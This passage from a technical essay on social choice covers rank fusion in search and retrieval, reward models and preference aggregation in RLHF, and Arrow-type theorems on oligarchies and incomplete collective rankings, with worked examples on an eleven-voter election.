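Five voters rank A first, two rank it second and four rank it third, so A's score is 5/61 + 2/62 + 4/63 = 0.1777. B scores 0.1780, C 0.1767 and D 0.1719, which gives the same ranking as Borda's rule, BACD. With so few positions, the score falls by almost the same amount from each position to the next, and B's lead is about 3 per cent of the distance between the highest and lowest possible scores, much like its one-point lead out of 33 under Borda's rule. A wins if the constant *k* is below 1, B wins if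 it is above 1, and the two tie at exactly 1. The ballots give no reason to choose one constant over another, and seven of the eleven voters prefer A to B, so B's lead is meaningless.

On long lists, reciprocal rank fusion differs greatly from Borda's rule. The step from first to second place is worth about 300 times as much as the step from 1,000th to 1,001st, while under Borda's rule the two steps are worth the same. This probably explains why Montague and Aslam found majority voting better than Borda's rule, while Cormack and colleagues found reciprocal rank fusion better than majority voting.

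Cormack and colleagues chose a constant of 60 in a pilot experiment that merged 30 configurations of one search system. The choice mattered little, since precision was 0.2123 with a constant of 10, 0.2145 with 60 and 0.2142 with 100. Condorcet-fuse scored 0.2074. In four further tests on systems submitted to TREC, reciprocal rank fusion beat Condorcet-fuse every time, by 1 to 6 per cent, and beat the best single system in three. In the other test, it did not beat the system that scored 0.352, which had used a human in the loop and which the near-copies had outvoted.

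The researchers suggest that the method works because one or two systems can lift a document past more widely popular ones by ranking it very high, whereas under majority voting many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones. The method treats a document's position as a sign of how strongly a system prefers it, which independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out. In search, researchers can at least check this assumption against human judgements of relevance.

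### Merging passages for language models

Hybrid retrieval now often serves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages relevant to a question and adds the best few to a language model's prompt. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the documentation of Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain's retrieval tool either recommended reciprocal rank fusion or offered no other method. OpenSearch and Weaviate instead rescale the retrievers' scores and combine those by default.

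The constant varies between systems. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) uses 60 and keeps only the ten best passages for later steps. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) uses 10, then rescores the top 100 with a second model. *DAPFAM* (2025), a benchmark for patent search, compared four constants and chose 30 for passages and 60 for whole documents.

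With only two lists, the constant determines how much agreement counts relative to a single high position. Suppose one retriever ranks a passage first and the other does not return it, so it scores only on the first list. With a constant of 60, a passage that both retrievers rank 61st scores higher. With a constant of 10, a passage with the same rank on both lists must be 11th or better to overtake it. If both retrievers put the same two passages at the top but in opposite orders, the passages' scores are equal, and the software must break the tie by something unrelated to relevance. That tie-break decides which passage moves on when the cutoff falls between them.

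Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often merging makes results worse. They combined BM25 with dense retrievers on seven public datasets, on subjects from medicine to finance, and scored the top ten results for each query. Their best method, a weighted average of the two retrievers' scores, did better on average than the main dense retriever on every dataset. But it did worse than that retriever on 8 to 21 per cent of queries, and worse than the better of the two retrievers on 13 to 48 per cent. The second comparison is harsh, since nobody knows in advance which retriever will be better on a given query.

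Reciprocal rank fusion did more harm than the weighted average wherever the dense retriever was clearly stronger, and it beat dense retrieval alone only where the two retrievers were about equally strong. It gives both retrievers an equal vote, which is a poor way to combine a reliable source with an unreliable one. Chauhan and Agarwal did not test whether fusion made a language model's answers worse. Most of the harm came from moving relevant documents lower within the top ten, which may matter little to a model that reads all ten.

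They also tried to predict when a system should use one retriever's complete ranking instead of merging the lists, which is different from leaving a pair unranked. Their predictions were only slightly better than chance and transferred poorly from one dataset to another. The retrievers' own scores may not help much either. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, tested 14 retrievers on queries that require reasoning and found that the score of the top result was a weak guide to whether the search had succeeded.

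### Bucket orders

Some merging methods can return a bucket order, which *Partial rankings* (2018) defines as a linear order with ties. Items in the same bucket share a rank. Fagin and colleagues studied such rankings in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* because databases often produce them. If a restaurant guide sorts its entries by price category, hundreds of restaurants share each position because they are equal by that criterion.

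To merge such rankings, one can find the bucket order with the smallest total distance from the inputs, as Kemeny's rule does for total orders. A pair adds 1 to the distance between two rankings if they put it in opposite orders, and a penalty *p* between 0 and 1 if only one of them ties it. With a penalty of one half, putting A, B and C in one bucket adds 5.5 for each of the three pairs, or 16.5 in total, compared with 12 for ABCD. At this penalty, a bucket never beats every total order if all voters submit strict rankings. The distances for any order of the bucket's items and for its reverse add up to exactly twice the bucket's distance, so at least one of them is no larger than the bucket's. With a penalty of one third, the bucket's total falls to 11 and the bucket wins.

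Another approach starts from the pairwise counts and treats a shared bucket as a prediction that the voters will split evenly. The counts for A against B, B against C, and C against A differ from an even split by 1.5, 3.5 and 0.5 votes, so the bucket's total error is 5.5. The ranking ABCD is treated as a prediction that everyone will agree with each of its comparisons. Its error is 12, so the bucket describes the votes better. *Finding Total and Partial Orders from Data for Seriation*, a 2008 talk on joint work with Aristides Gionis and others, similarly defends buckets because a total order can mislead by fitting noise when groups of items have practically equal ranks.

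Both approaches treat items in the same bucket as tied. In the second, most of the bucket's error comes from tying B and C, because nine of the eleven voters prefer B to C. Leaving B and C unranked would not mean they are tied, so the 9–2 split would not count as an error.

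## How alignment training merges conflicting judgements

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators act as the voters and answers are the items being ranked. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

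RLHF assumes that one true reward lies behind all the judgements and that departures from it are noise. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that fitting a reward model to judgements from people with different preferences amounts to aggregating those preferences opaquely. Search engineers can check a merged ranking against relevance judgements, but AI developers have no similar check on contested questions, because the annotators' preferences are themselves the standard.

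### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which converts differences in reward into probabilities. If answers X and Y have rewards *r*(X) and *r*(Y), the probability that an annotator prefers X to Y is

P(X over Y) = σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent probability. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so one answer's reward can be fixed at zero.

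The fitted rewards are those that make the recorded judgements most probable. They minimise the loss

L = −Σ log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss if the preferred answer has a much higher reward, and a lot if it has a much lower one.

Suppose A, B and C are three answers to one prompt, and the eleven voters are annotators who compare every pair. The fitted rewards are about 0.62 for B, 0.50 for A and 0 for C. They predict the votes badly:

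| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 of 11 (64%) | 47% |
| B over C | 9 of 11 (82%) | 65% |
| C over A | 6 of 11 (55%) | 38% |

The model predicts that 53 per cent prefer B to A, but only four of the eleven do. It underestimates all three majorities in the cycle by 17 percentage points each. Rewards place the answers on a single scale, which cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A.

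D loses every comparison, so lowering its reward always reduces the loss, and no finite reward minimizes it. A common remedy is to add a small penalty for rewards far from zero.

The last step trains the language model to get a high average reward while staying close to its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation, in which training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

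A larger β therefore turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. If the original model gives A, B and C equal probability, a β of 1 changes this to 41 per cent for B, 36 for A and 22 for C. With a β of 10, B gets 78 per cent, A 22 and C almost nothing. With a large enough β, the model would give answer B nearly every time, even though B's lead in reward is only 0.12 and seven of the eleven annotators prefer A.

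Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to training with a separate reward model, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods have the same ideal solution, so they merge disagreements in the same way.

### Why the rewards follow Borda's rule

The fitted rewards rank the answers BAC, as Borda's rule does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this always happens under two idealised conditions: the data cover every pair of answers equally, and the reward model can give each answer any reward independently of the others. Mathematicians had studied closely related results since the 1920s.

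Let *p*(X, Y) be the share of annotators who prefer X to Y. If *r*(X) rises slightly, the loss from comparing X with Y changes at the rate σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)) − *p*(X, Y), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all of X's rivals, so

Σ *p*(X, Y) = Σ σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)), summing over every Y other than X.

The left side is X's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. For A, the left side is (7 + 5)/11, or 1.09, and the right side is 0.47 + 0.62, also 1.09.

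A higher total requires a higher reward. To show this, we add one half to both sides, as if each answer also split the vote evenly with itself. The right side is now *f*(*r*(X)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(Z)) over all answers Z, including X. This function is the same for every answer and increases with *t*, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The penalty for large rewards adds a term to the right side that also increases with *r*(X), so the conclusion still holds.

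The errors in the table are equal in size because the equation requires each answer's predicted total to match its actual total. If the model underestimates A against B, it must therefore overestimate A against C by the same amount.

Reward models thus share the weaknesses of Borda's rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that one of these is that the rule may not rank a Condorcet winner first. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule more favourably, as one that tends to rank broadly acceptable answers above those a narrow majority supports. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

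Many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, because an answer's total is now the number of majorities it wins. In the example, A, B and C tie under Copeland's rule, so their fitted rewards are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, including B against C, where nine of the eleven annotators agree.

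### Near-duplicate answers

Adding a near-copy of A to the election changed the winner under Borda's rule. Training sets can also contain near-copies, because the answers in them usually come from a language model, which may write the same answer many times in slightly different words.

Suppose the data also contain a paraphrase of B, and the annotators split evenly between the two versions. Their preferences among A, B and C stay the same. A beats each version of B by 7 to 4, so its Borda score rises to 19, while B's rises only to 18.5, and A now has the highest reward. Adding a paraphrase of C instead, again without changing those preferences, would increase B's lead over A from one point to five.

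Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit has this weakness even with unlimited data. They call a method robust to approximate clones if the change in rewards from adding an answer can be made as small as desired by making that answer similar enough to an existing one. In their counterexample, three groups of annotators have preferences that form a cycle, and copying one answer moves first place from the second answer to the third. The proof assumes that the reward model is unrestricted and that preferences occur in the same proportions in the data as in the population, so neither poor sampling nor a badly designed network causes the problem.

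To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-duplicates split the weight of one answer. If B and its paraphrase each count as half an answer, B regains its one-point lead over A. They prove that the weighted fit is robust, provided that annotators value similar answers similarly. The method still needs a definition of similarity, and a measure that treats a small but important change of wording as a paraphrase would give the changed answer too little weight.

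They also ran a simulation in which a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions focusing on romance had the highest average reward at first, but those focusing on art did once the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers built the example to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how often it occurs in practice.

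### Overruling a unanimous preference

An unrestricted reward model respects unanimity, because an answer that every annotator ranks above another has a higher Borda score. But it cannot score an answer that nobody has compared. Real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, so changing the reward of one answer changes the rewards of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to many annotators' rankings can contradict a preference they all share. In their model, each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each annotator ranks answers by their own weighted sum of the same features, and the developers know every annotator's complete ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

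A version of their counterexample has three main answers with two features each, P (2, 1), Q (1, 1) and R (0, 0). Three-quarters of the annotators rank them PQR, and the rest rank them RQP. The best rewards are about 1.5 for P, 0.75 for Q and 0 for R. The first feature alone produces these rewards with a weight of 0.75, so the second gets a weight of zero.

Each answer now gets a near-copy. The copy of R loses a little of the first feature and gains half as much of the second. Every annotator prefers this copy to R. The majority likes the first feature but cares four times as much about the second, while the minority dislikes the first and ignores the second. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely affect the fitted weights. The reward model therefore still gives the first feature a positive weight and the second almost none, so it ranks R above its copy even though every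 annotator prefers the copy.

The fit makes this mistake because the loss depends mostly on the large differences between P, Q and R, where the annotators disagree, and hardly at all on the small difference on which they all agree. Majority labels do not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity. They avoid this with a version of Copeland's rule that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference.

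The theorem shows that the failure can happen, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The proof covers only fixed features, but developers often adjust the features during training. However, Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer reward models.

### What comparisons reveal about welfare

One might judge a trained model by how much its answers benefit people on average, counting strong preferences more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

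More comparisons of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose two-thirds of judgements favour answer Y over answer X. Every annotator might slightly prefer Y, with a difference in reward of 0.69, and choose it two-thirds of the time. Or half the annotators might strongly prefer Y and almost always choose it, while the other half slightly prefer X and choose Y one-third of the time. Both populations produce the same two-thirds split, but the average benefit of Y over X can be arbitrarily larger in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like these to prove that no method can always recover the average reward, even from unlimited comparisons.

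An even split is just as ambiguous. Halpern and colleagues note that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. A reward model gives the answers equal rewards in both cases, so equal rewards do not show that people consider the answers equally good. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough to distinguish such populations, given further assumptions about people's preferences.

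Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this missing information can reduce average welfare. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means some population gets only a fifth of the utility it could have had.

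Their results assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better. The results concern a single prompt and unlimited comparisons, and the approximate values apply when η is large:

| Method | Distortion if the model may change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
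|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | at least about η, at most of order η² | grows at least exponentially with η, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| Lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per person | about η/2 | about η/2 |

When η is 10, a person chooses an answer worth 0.1 more to them 73 per cent of the time. At that value, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee more than a fifth of the best average utility. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when the two answers in a comparison are not chosen independently. These are worst cases, and the gap between the methods may be much smaller for real groups of annotators.

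Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence from real annotations in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, where some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25 per cent for one trained on both.

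They then trained reward models on the combined data to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. Helpful but harmful answers tended to have a wide range because the two sets of judgements conflicted, and a single score had discarded that disagreement. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced the 25 per cent to 20 or 13 per cent, depending on the type of model, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by only about two percentage points.

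### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two language models, rather than converting people's comparisons of answers into rewards. Both models answer the same prompt, and each is trained to write the answer that people are more likely to prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing how it answers. In practice, a model competes against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

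For a single prompt with a fixed set of answers and no penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, an older idea from voting theory. A maximal lottery chooses an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no rival answer beats the random choice on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. In a cycle, it divides the probability among several answers.

In the example, A beats B by a margin of 3 votes, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. With three answers in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 7/11, B gets 1/11 and C gets 3/11. (The denominator is the sum of the three margins, and it equals the number of voters only by coincidence.)

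To verify this, compare the lottery with each answer in turn:

- Against A, the lottery loses by 3 when it draws B and wins by 1 when it draws C. The average margin is (−3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/11 = 0.
- Against B, it wins by 3 when it draws A and loses by 7 when it draws C. The average margin is (3 × 7 − 7 × 3)/11 = 0.
- Against C, it loses by 1 when it draws A and wins by 7 when it draws B. The average margin is (−1 × 7 + 7 × 1)/11 = 0.

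It beats D by 11 votes whichever answer it draws, so D gets no probability.

B has the highest reward but the lowest probability in the lottery. A does well because only C beats it, and C is risky to choose because it loses heavily to B. The lottery also handles exact duplicates, since a copy of B would only share B's 1/11 probability. Near-duplicates can still change the probabilities, however similar they are, because a tiny improvement counts as a unanimous victory if everyone notices it.

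Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answers to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one, since any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. But a maximal lottery does not choose answers in proportion to their support. If A and B are the only answers and the annotators prefer A by 7 to 4, the lottery always chooses A, so the four who prefer B have no influence. Randomising also does not remove the conflict within a cycle, because whichever of the three answers a user receives, a majority of the annotators would have preferred one of the others.

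Another option is to train several reward models, such as one for each of the three groups of annotators in the example. If these models are weighted 5, 4 and 2, their combined predictions could match every pairwise count. Developers must then decide which reward model to use for a given user, or whether to show several answers side by side.

### When a single reward is enough

Despite these problems, a single reward can still be a good choice for some tasks. If annotators are checking whether a summary is accurate, for example, most of their disagreements may be mistakes, and combining many judgements cancels out the errors. Procaccia and colleagues note that when all the data come from one person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted rewards approach that person's true rewards as the number of comparisons grows. The same holds for many people with identical rewards. Halpern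 and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

A single reward can be adequate even when people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues suppose that each person's utility for an answer is the average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, then, under a mild further condition, the fitted rewards rank the answers by average utility. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution assumption, because information about the grants divides users far more than the alternative does. True majority cycles can't occur under these assumptions either, because a majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility.

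Pooling judgements is also practical, because each annotator usually judges only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, too few to fit a separate reward model for each person. Pooling lets comparisons on one prompt inform the scores on another.

Developers can partly check whether a single reward fits their data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. In the example, the last two odds are 7/4 and 9/2, so 89 per cent of annotators should prefer A to C, but only 45 per cent do. With many annotators, a gap this large would rule out a single shared reward. But a good fit does not prove that people agree. With only two answers, a single reward can match any split exactly, so the two populations that choose Y two-thirds of the time would both pass.

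## What Arrow's conditions allow when gaps are permitted

The proof of Arrow's theorem uses completeness to rank a pair that the procedure might otherwise leave unranked. A procedure that may leave pairs unranked can meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. However, Weymark (1984) proved in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that every such procedure has an oligarchy, a fixed group that decides any comparison on which its members agree. Each member can also block any ranking of a pair that opposes their own preference.

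### Weymark's theorem

The theorem assumes at least three items and a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks all the items, possibly with ties. The procedure must accept every possible profile, respect unanimity and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Its collective ranking must be transitive but may contain both ties and gaps. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one oligarchy, and it has two powers:

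- If all its members strictly prefer X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y, whatever the other voters think.
- If any member strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking neither puts Y above X nor ties them.

When two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair of alternatives, each blocks the other's ranking and both block a tie, so the pair stays unranked. Other voters can affect the ranking of a pair only when some member is indifferent between the two alternatives.

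A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, so the theorem still permits dictatorship. It also permits any larger group, and the coverage of the ranking depends on how much the members disagree. In the eleven-voter election, there are five possibilities for an oligarchy that is not a single voter:

| Ballots the members hold | Collective ranking | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, such as ABCD | That ballot | 6 of 6 |
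| ABCD and BCAD | B above C, and all three above D | 4 of 6 |
| ABCD and CABD | A above B, and all three above D | 4 of 6 |
| BCAD and CABD | C above A, and all three above D | 4 of 6 |
| ABCD, BCAD and CABD | A, B and C above D | 3 of 6 |

Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. An oligarchy of one ABCD voter and one BCAD voter returns the same partial order as the nine-vote requirement. But the oligarchy ranks B above C because its two members do, and it would still do so if the other nine voters all preferred C.

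### How the proof works

The proof of Arrow's theorem showed that a group that gets its way on one pair, against everyone else's opposition, can do so on every pair. That step needs transitivity, unanimity and IIA, but not completeness. By a similar argument, the group also gets its way when some of the others are indifferent or agree with it. Weymark calls such a group decisive.

By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. Because the number of voters is finite, there must be a smallest decisive group. If it has one member, that voter is a dictator. If it has more, suppose at least one member prefers X to Y and at least one does not. To show that Y cannot rank above X or tie with it, Weymark adds a third item, W, and constructs this profile:

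- Members who prefer X to Y rank the items XWY.
- Members who prefer Y to X rank them YXW.
- Members who are indifferent between X and Y put both above W.
- Everyone outside the group puts W first and keeps their own order of X and Y.

Every member of the smallest decisive group prefers X to W, so the collective ranking puts X above W. If Y were above X or tied with it, transitivity would put Y above W too. But the only voters who prefer Y to W are the members who do not prefer X to Y. The ranking would then match their preference against everyone else's, which would make them a decisive group smaller than the smallest one. So Y is neither above X nor tied with it. By IIA, the same holds in every profile with the same preferences between X and Y, wherever W stands.

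If the ranking had to be complete, the procedure would have to rank X above Y. The members who prefer X would then determine the result even if everyone else preferred Y, so they too would form a decisive group that is too small. With a complete ranking, the smallest decisive group must therefore be a single voter. When gaps are allowed, the procedure can avoid the contradiction by leaving X and Y unranked relative to each other.

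The same reasoning shows why a procedure cannot simply follow large majorities. Suppose no group smaller than the whole electorate of eleven is decisive, but the procedure ranks A above B because seven voters prefer A. Let those seven rank the items ABW and the other four BWA. Everyone prefers B to W, so transitivity puts A above W, although only the seven prefer A to W. The seven would then be decisive on every pair, which contradicts the assumption.

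Raising the requirement to nine of the eleven votes does not help, because the voters who belong to both of two decisive groups are themselves decisive. Suppose these common members rank XYZ, the rest of one group ZXY, the rest of the other YZX, and everyone else ZYX. The first group agrees on X over Y and the second on Y over Z, so the collective ranking puts X above Z, which only the common members prefer. If every group of nine were decisive, the voters common to any number of such groups would therefore be decisive too. But six groups of nine can be chosen so that no voter belongs to all of them. The procedure would then have to rank X above Z even when everybody prefers Z to X, which violates unanimity.

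Asking people for ratings instead of rankings does not avoid the theorem either. Weymark notes that it still holds when each person's ratings show how far apart the items are, as long as ratings cannot be compared between people. The distance between two items in one person's ratings is informative only relative to other items, and under IIA, the procedure cannot use other items when it compares a pair.

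### Gibbard's theorem and ties that are not transitive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already found oligarchies while keeping completeness. He wrote his proof in 1969–70 but did not publish it until *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014). He was examining a proposal by Frederic Schick, who had challenged Arrow's assumption that collective ties must be transitive. Under this proposal, the ranking must still compare every pair, and if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it must put X above Z. But it may tie X with Y and Y with Z without tying X with Z.

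Gibbard proved that Arrow's remaining conditions again lead to an oligarchy. The difference is that a disagreement among its members now produces a tie. Weymark derived both results from a more general theorem, which requires only that strict comparisons be transitive:

| Are ties transitive too? | May pairs stay unranked? | Who decides | Result when two members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not necessarily | Yes | An oligarchy | A tie or an unranked pair |
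| Not necessarily | No | An oligarchy | A tie |
| Yes | Yes | An oligarchy | An unranked pair |
| Yes | No | A dictator | Cannot arise |

Gaps record the disagreement more naturally than ties do. If all eleven voters form the oligarchy, Gibbard's kind of procedure ties B with both A and A+, a slight improvement on A, even though it ranks A+ above A. Leaving B unranked against both avoids treating B as equal to two items that are not equal to each other.

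### When one objector is enough

A small oligarchy is unfair to those outside it. If the procedure must treat all voters equally, so that exchanging two people's ballots never changes the result, the oligarchy must include everyone. Weymark showed that adding the strong Pareto principle then leaves only one procedure. This principle extends unanimity to cases where some voters are indifferent. If everyone considers X at least as good as Y, the collective ranking must too, and if at least one of them strictly prefers X, the ranking must put X above Y.

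The remaining procedure is the strong Pareto rule. It ranks X above Y if at least one voter prefers X and nobody prefers Y, ties them if everyone is indifferent, and otherwise leaves them unranked. No other rule works because if any voter prefers Y to X, that voter's veto prevents X from ranking above Y or level with it, and if nobody prefers Y to X, the strong Pareto principle determines the ranking.

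Sen had earlier studied the Pareto extension rule, which matches the Pareto rule except that it declares a tie wherever voters disagree. He proved that it is the only rule that meets the same conditions when the ranking must be complete but its ties need not be transitive, and Weymark gives another proof using Gibbard's theorem. When no voter is indifferent between items, both rules leave the same items undominated (with nothing ranked above them), so a group that only wants a shortlist can use either.

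In the election, the strong Pareto rule puts D last and leaves A, B and C unranked. It cannot rank B above C, although nine of the eleven voters do, because the two CABD voters prefer C. The Pareto extension rule ties A, B and C. If one voter moves D to the top of their ballot, D is no longer everyone's last choice, and the strong Pareto rule ranks no pair.

The rule also ranks fewer pairs as more people vote. Suppose 95 per cent of a large population prefer X to Y. Eleven people drawn at random will all prefer X about 57 per cent of the time, but a hundred will only 0.6 per cent of the time. The rule therefore becomes less likely to rank X above Y even as the votes give stronger evidence that most of the population prefers X.

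Gibbard called such systems liberum veto oligarchies, after the rule that let any deputy in the old Polish parliament block its decisions. He thought they were poor systems however many oligarchs they had. A few oligarchs can impose whatever they agree on on everyone else, a large number will rarely agree, and if everyone is an oligarch, decision-making is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

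This criticism is strongest when a group has to act. In a published ranking that includes only comparisons everyone accepts, a gap may describe the votes accurately. But the strong Pareto rule leaves the same gap for a 10–1 split as for a 6–5 split, so readers cannot tell whether one voter objected or nearly half did.

### Degrees of support

Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, respond to this problem by giving each comparison a degree of truth instead of a verdict. Under their proportional rule, the degree is the share of voters who support the comparison. In the election, "A is better than B" is true to degree 0.64, "B is better than C" to degree 0.82, and each comparison with D to degree 1. Every voter still has a weak veto, since one objector can keep a comparison from reaching 1 but cannot reduce it to 0 if others support it.

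Whether the rule is transitive depends on how one defines transitivity for degrees. One could require the degree of A over C to be at least the product of the degrees of A over B and B over C. That product is 0.52, but only five of the eleven voters prefer A to C, a degree of 0.45, so the rule fails. A more lenient standard requires only the sum of the two degrees minus 1, which is also 0.45, so the rule passes. The proportional rule always meets this standard for strict rankings, because every voter who does not prefer A to C must rank B above A or C above B.

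Duddy and Piggins prove that how strong the vetoes must be depends on whether two positive degrees can combine to zero. If they cannot, as under multiplication, every oligarch can force a comparison to zero. If they can, as 0.5 and 0.5 do under the lenient standard, the weak vetoes of the proportional rule are possible.

The degrees keep the information that the strong Pareto rule discards, but they are the pairwise counts in another form. Anyone who needs a ranking must still choose how much support a comparison requires, and Weymark's theorem applies to the resulting ranking.

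### Requiring at least one comparison

One might accept gaps but object to a procedure that sometimes ranks nothing. *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Cato, 2018) studies a condition that rules this out, called minimal comparability. It requires the procedure to compare at least one pair of distinct items in every profile, though it may declare them tied. If a procedure meets this condition, accepts every profile, returns a transitive ranking, and satisfies unanimity and IIA, it has a dictator.

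The reason follows from Weymark's theorem. If an oligarchy had two members, they might submit opposite rankings, such as ABCD and DCBA. They would disagree on all six pairs, leaving them all unranked. Only an oligarchy with one member excludes this possibility.

Minimal comparability is stronger than it looks because it applies to every profile, however divided the voters are. If five voters rank the items ABCD, five rank them DCBA and one is indifferent among them, it is hard to see which comparison a fair procedure should make. To be informative, a procedure needs to rank some pairs when voters largely agree, but it need not rank any in this case.

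Cato (2020), in *Incompleteness, regularity, and collective preference*, considered regularity, a condition that separates gaps from ties. It requires that for every unranked pair, some third item ranks above or below one of the two and is unranked against the other. For example, if A and B are unranked, A+ is such an item if it ranks above A but is unranked against B. A profile that leaves everything unranked contains no such item, so regularity also leads to a dictator.

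This condition is harder to defend as a requirement on every ranking, because whether a ranking meets it depends on which items are on the list. With only A, B, C and D, the strong Pareto ranking fails the condition, because D is below both A and B, and C is unranked against both. If A+ is added, the gap between A and B passes, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

### Voters who leave gaps themselves

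Voters may also be unable to compare some items. In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues give the example of someone who can easily compare two apartments, but not an apartment with a house. They allow every voter to submit a transitive ranking with gaps, so they must distinguish several kinds of dictator. A voter is a weak dictator if, whenever they prefer X to Y, the collective ranking either puts X above Y or leaves the pair unranked.

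Pini and colleagues prove that with at least two voters and at least three items, every procedure that respects unanimity and IIA has a weak dictator if the collective ranking meets two conditions. It must be transitive, and either all the items with nothing above them or all the items with nothing below them must be tied with one another.

The proof moves one item, X, from the bottom to the top of the ballots, one voter at a time. At every stage, each voter has X alone at one end of their ballot, and X must be at one end of the collective ranking too. If X ranked between two other items, every voter could put those two in the order opposite to the collective one without moving X relative to either. Unanimity would then require the opposite order, while IIA and transitivity would preserve the original one. X therefore moves straight from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top at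 some voter's turn. The rest of the proof shows that the procedure can never contradict this voter on any pair.

The condition on the ends prevents the procedure from leaving every item unranked, since each item would then be at both the top and the bottom without being tied to the others. If all voters submit complete rankings, the weak dictator is a full dictator, by Cato's argument. The strong Pareto rule makes every voter a weak dictator, but it can violate the condition. For example, it leaves every item unranked when two voters submit opposite rankings.

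Pini and colleagues also identify cases where no weak dictator is necessary. They use a version of majority voting that ranks X above Y only if the voters who prefer X outnumber all those who prefer Y or leave the pair unranked. The resulting ranking is transitive if every way of filling the gaps in the ballots satisfies Sen's sufficient condition for a transitive majority ranking. It is also transitive if, among any three items, no voter does more than rank one item above one or both of the others.

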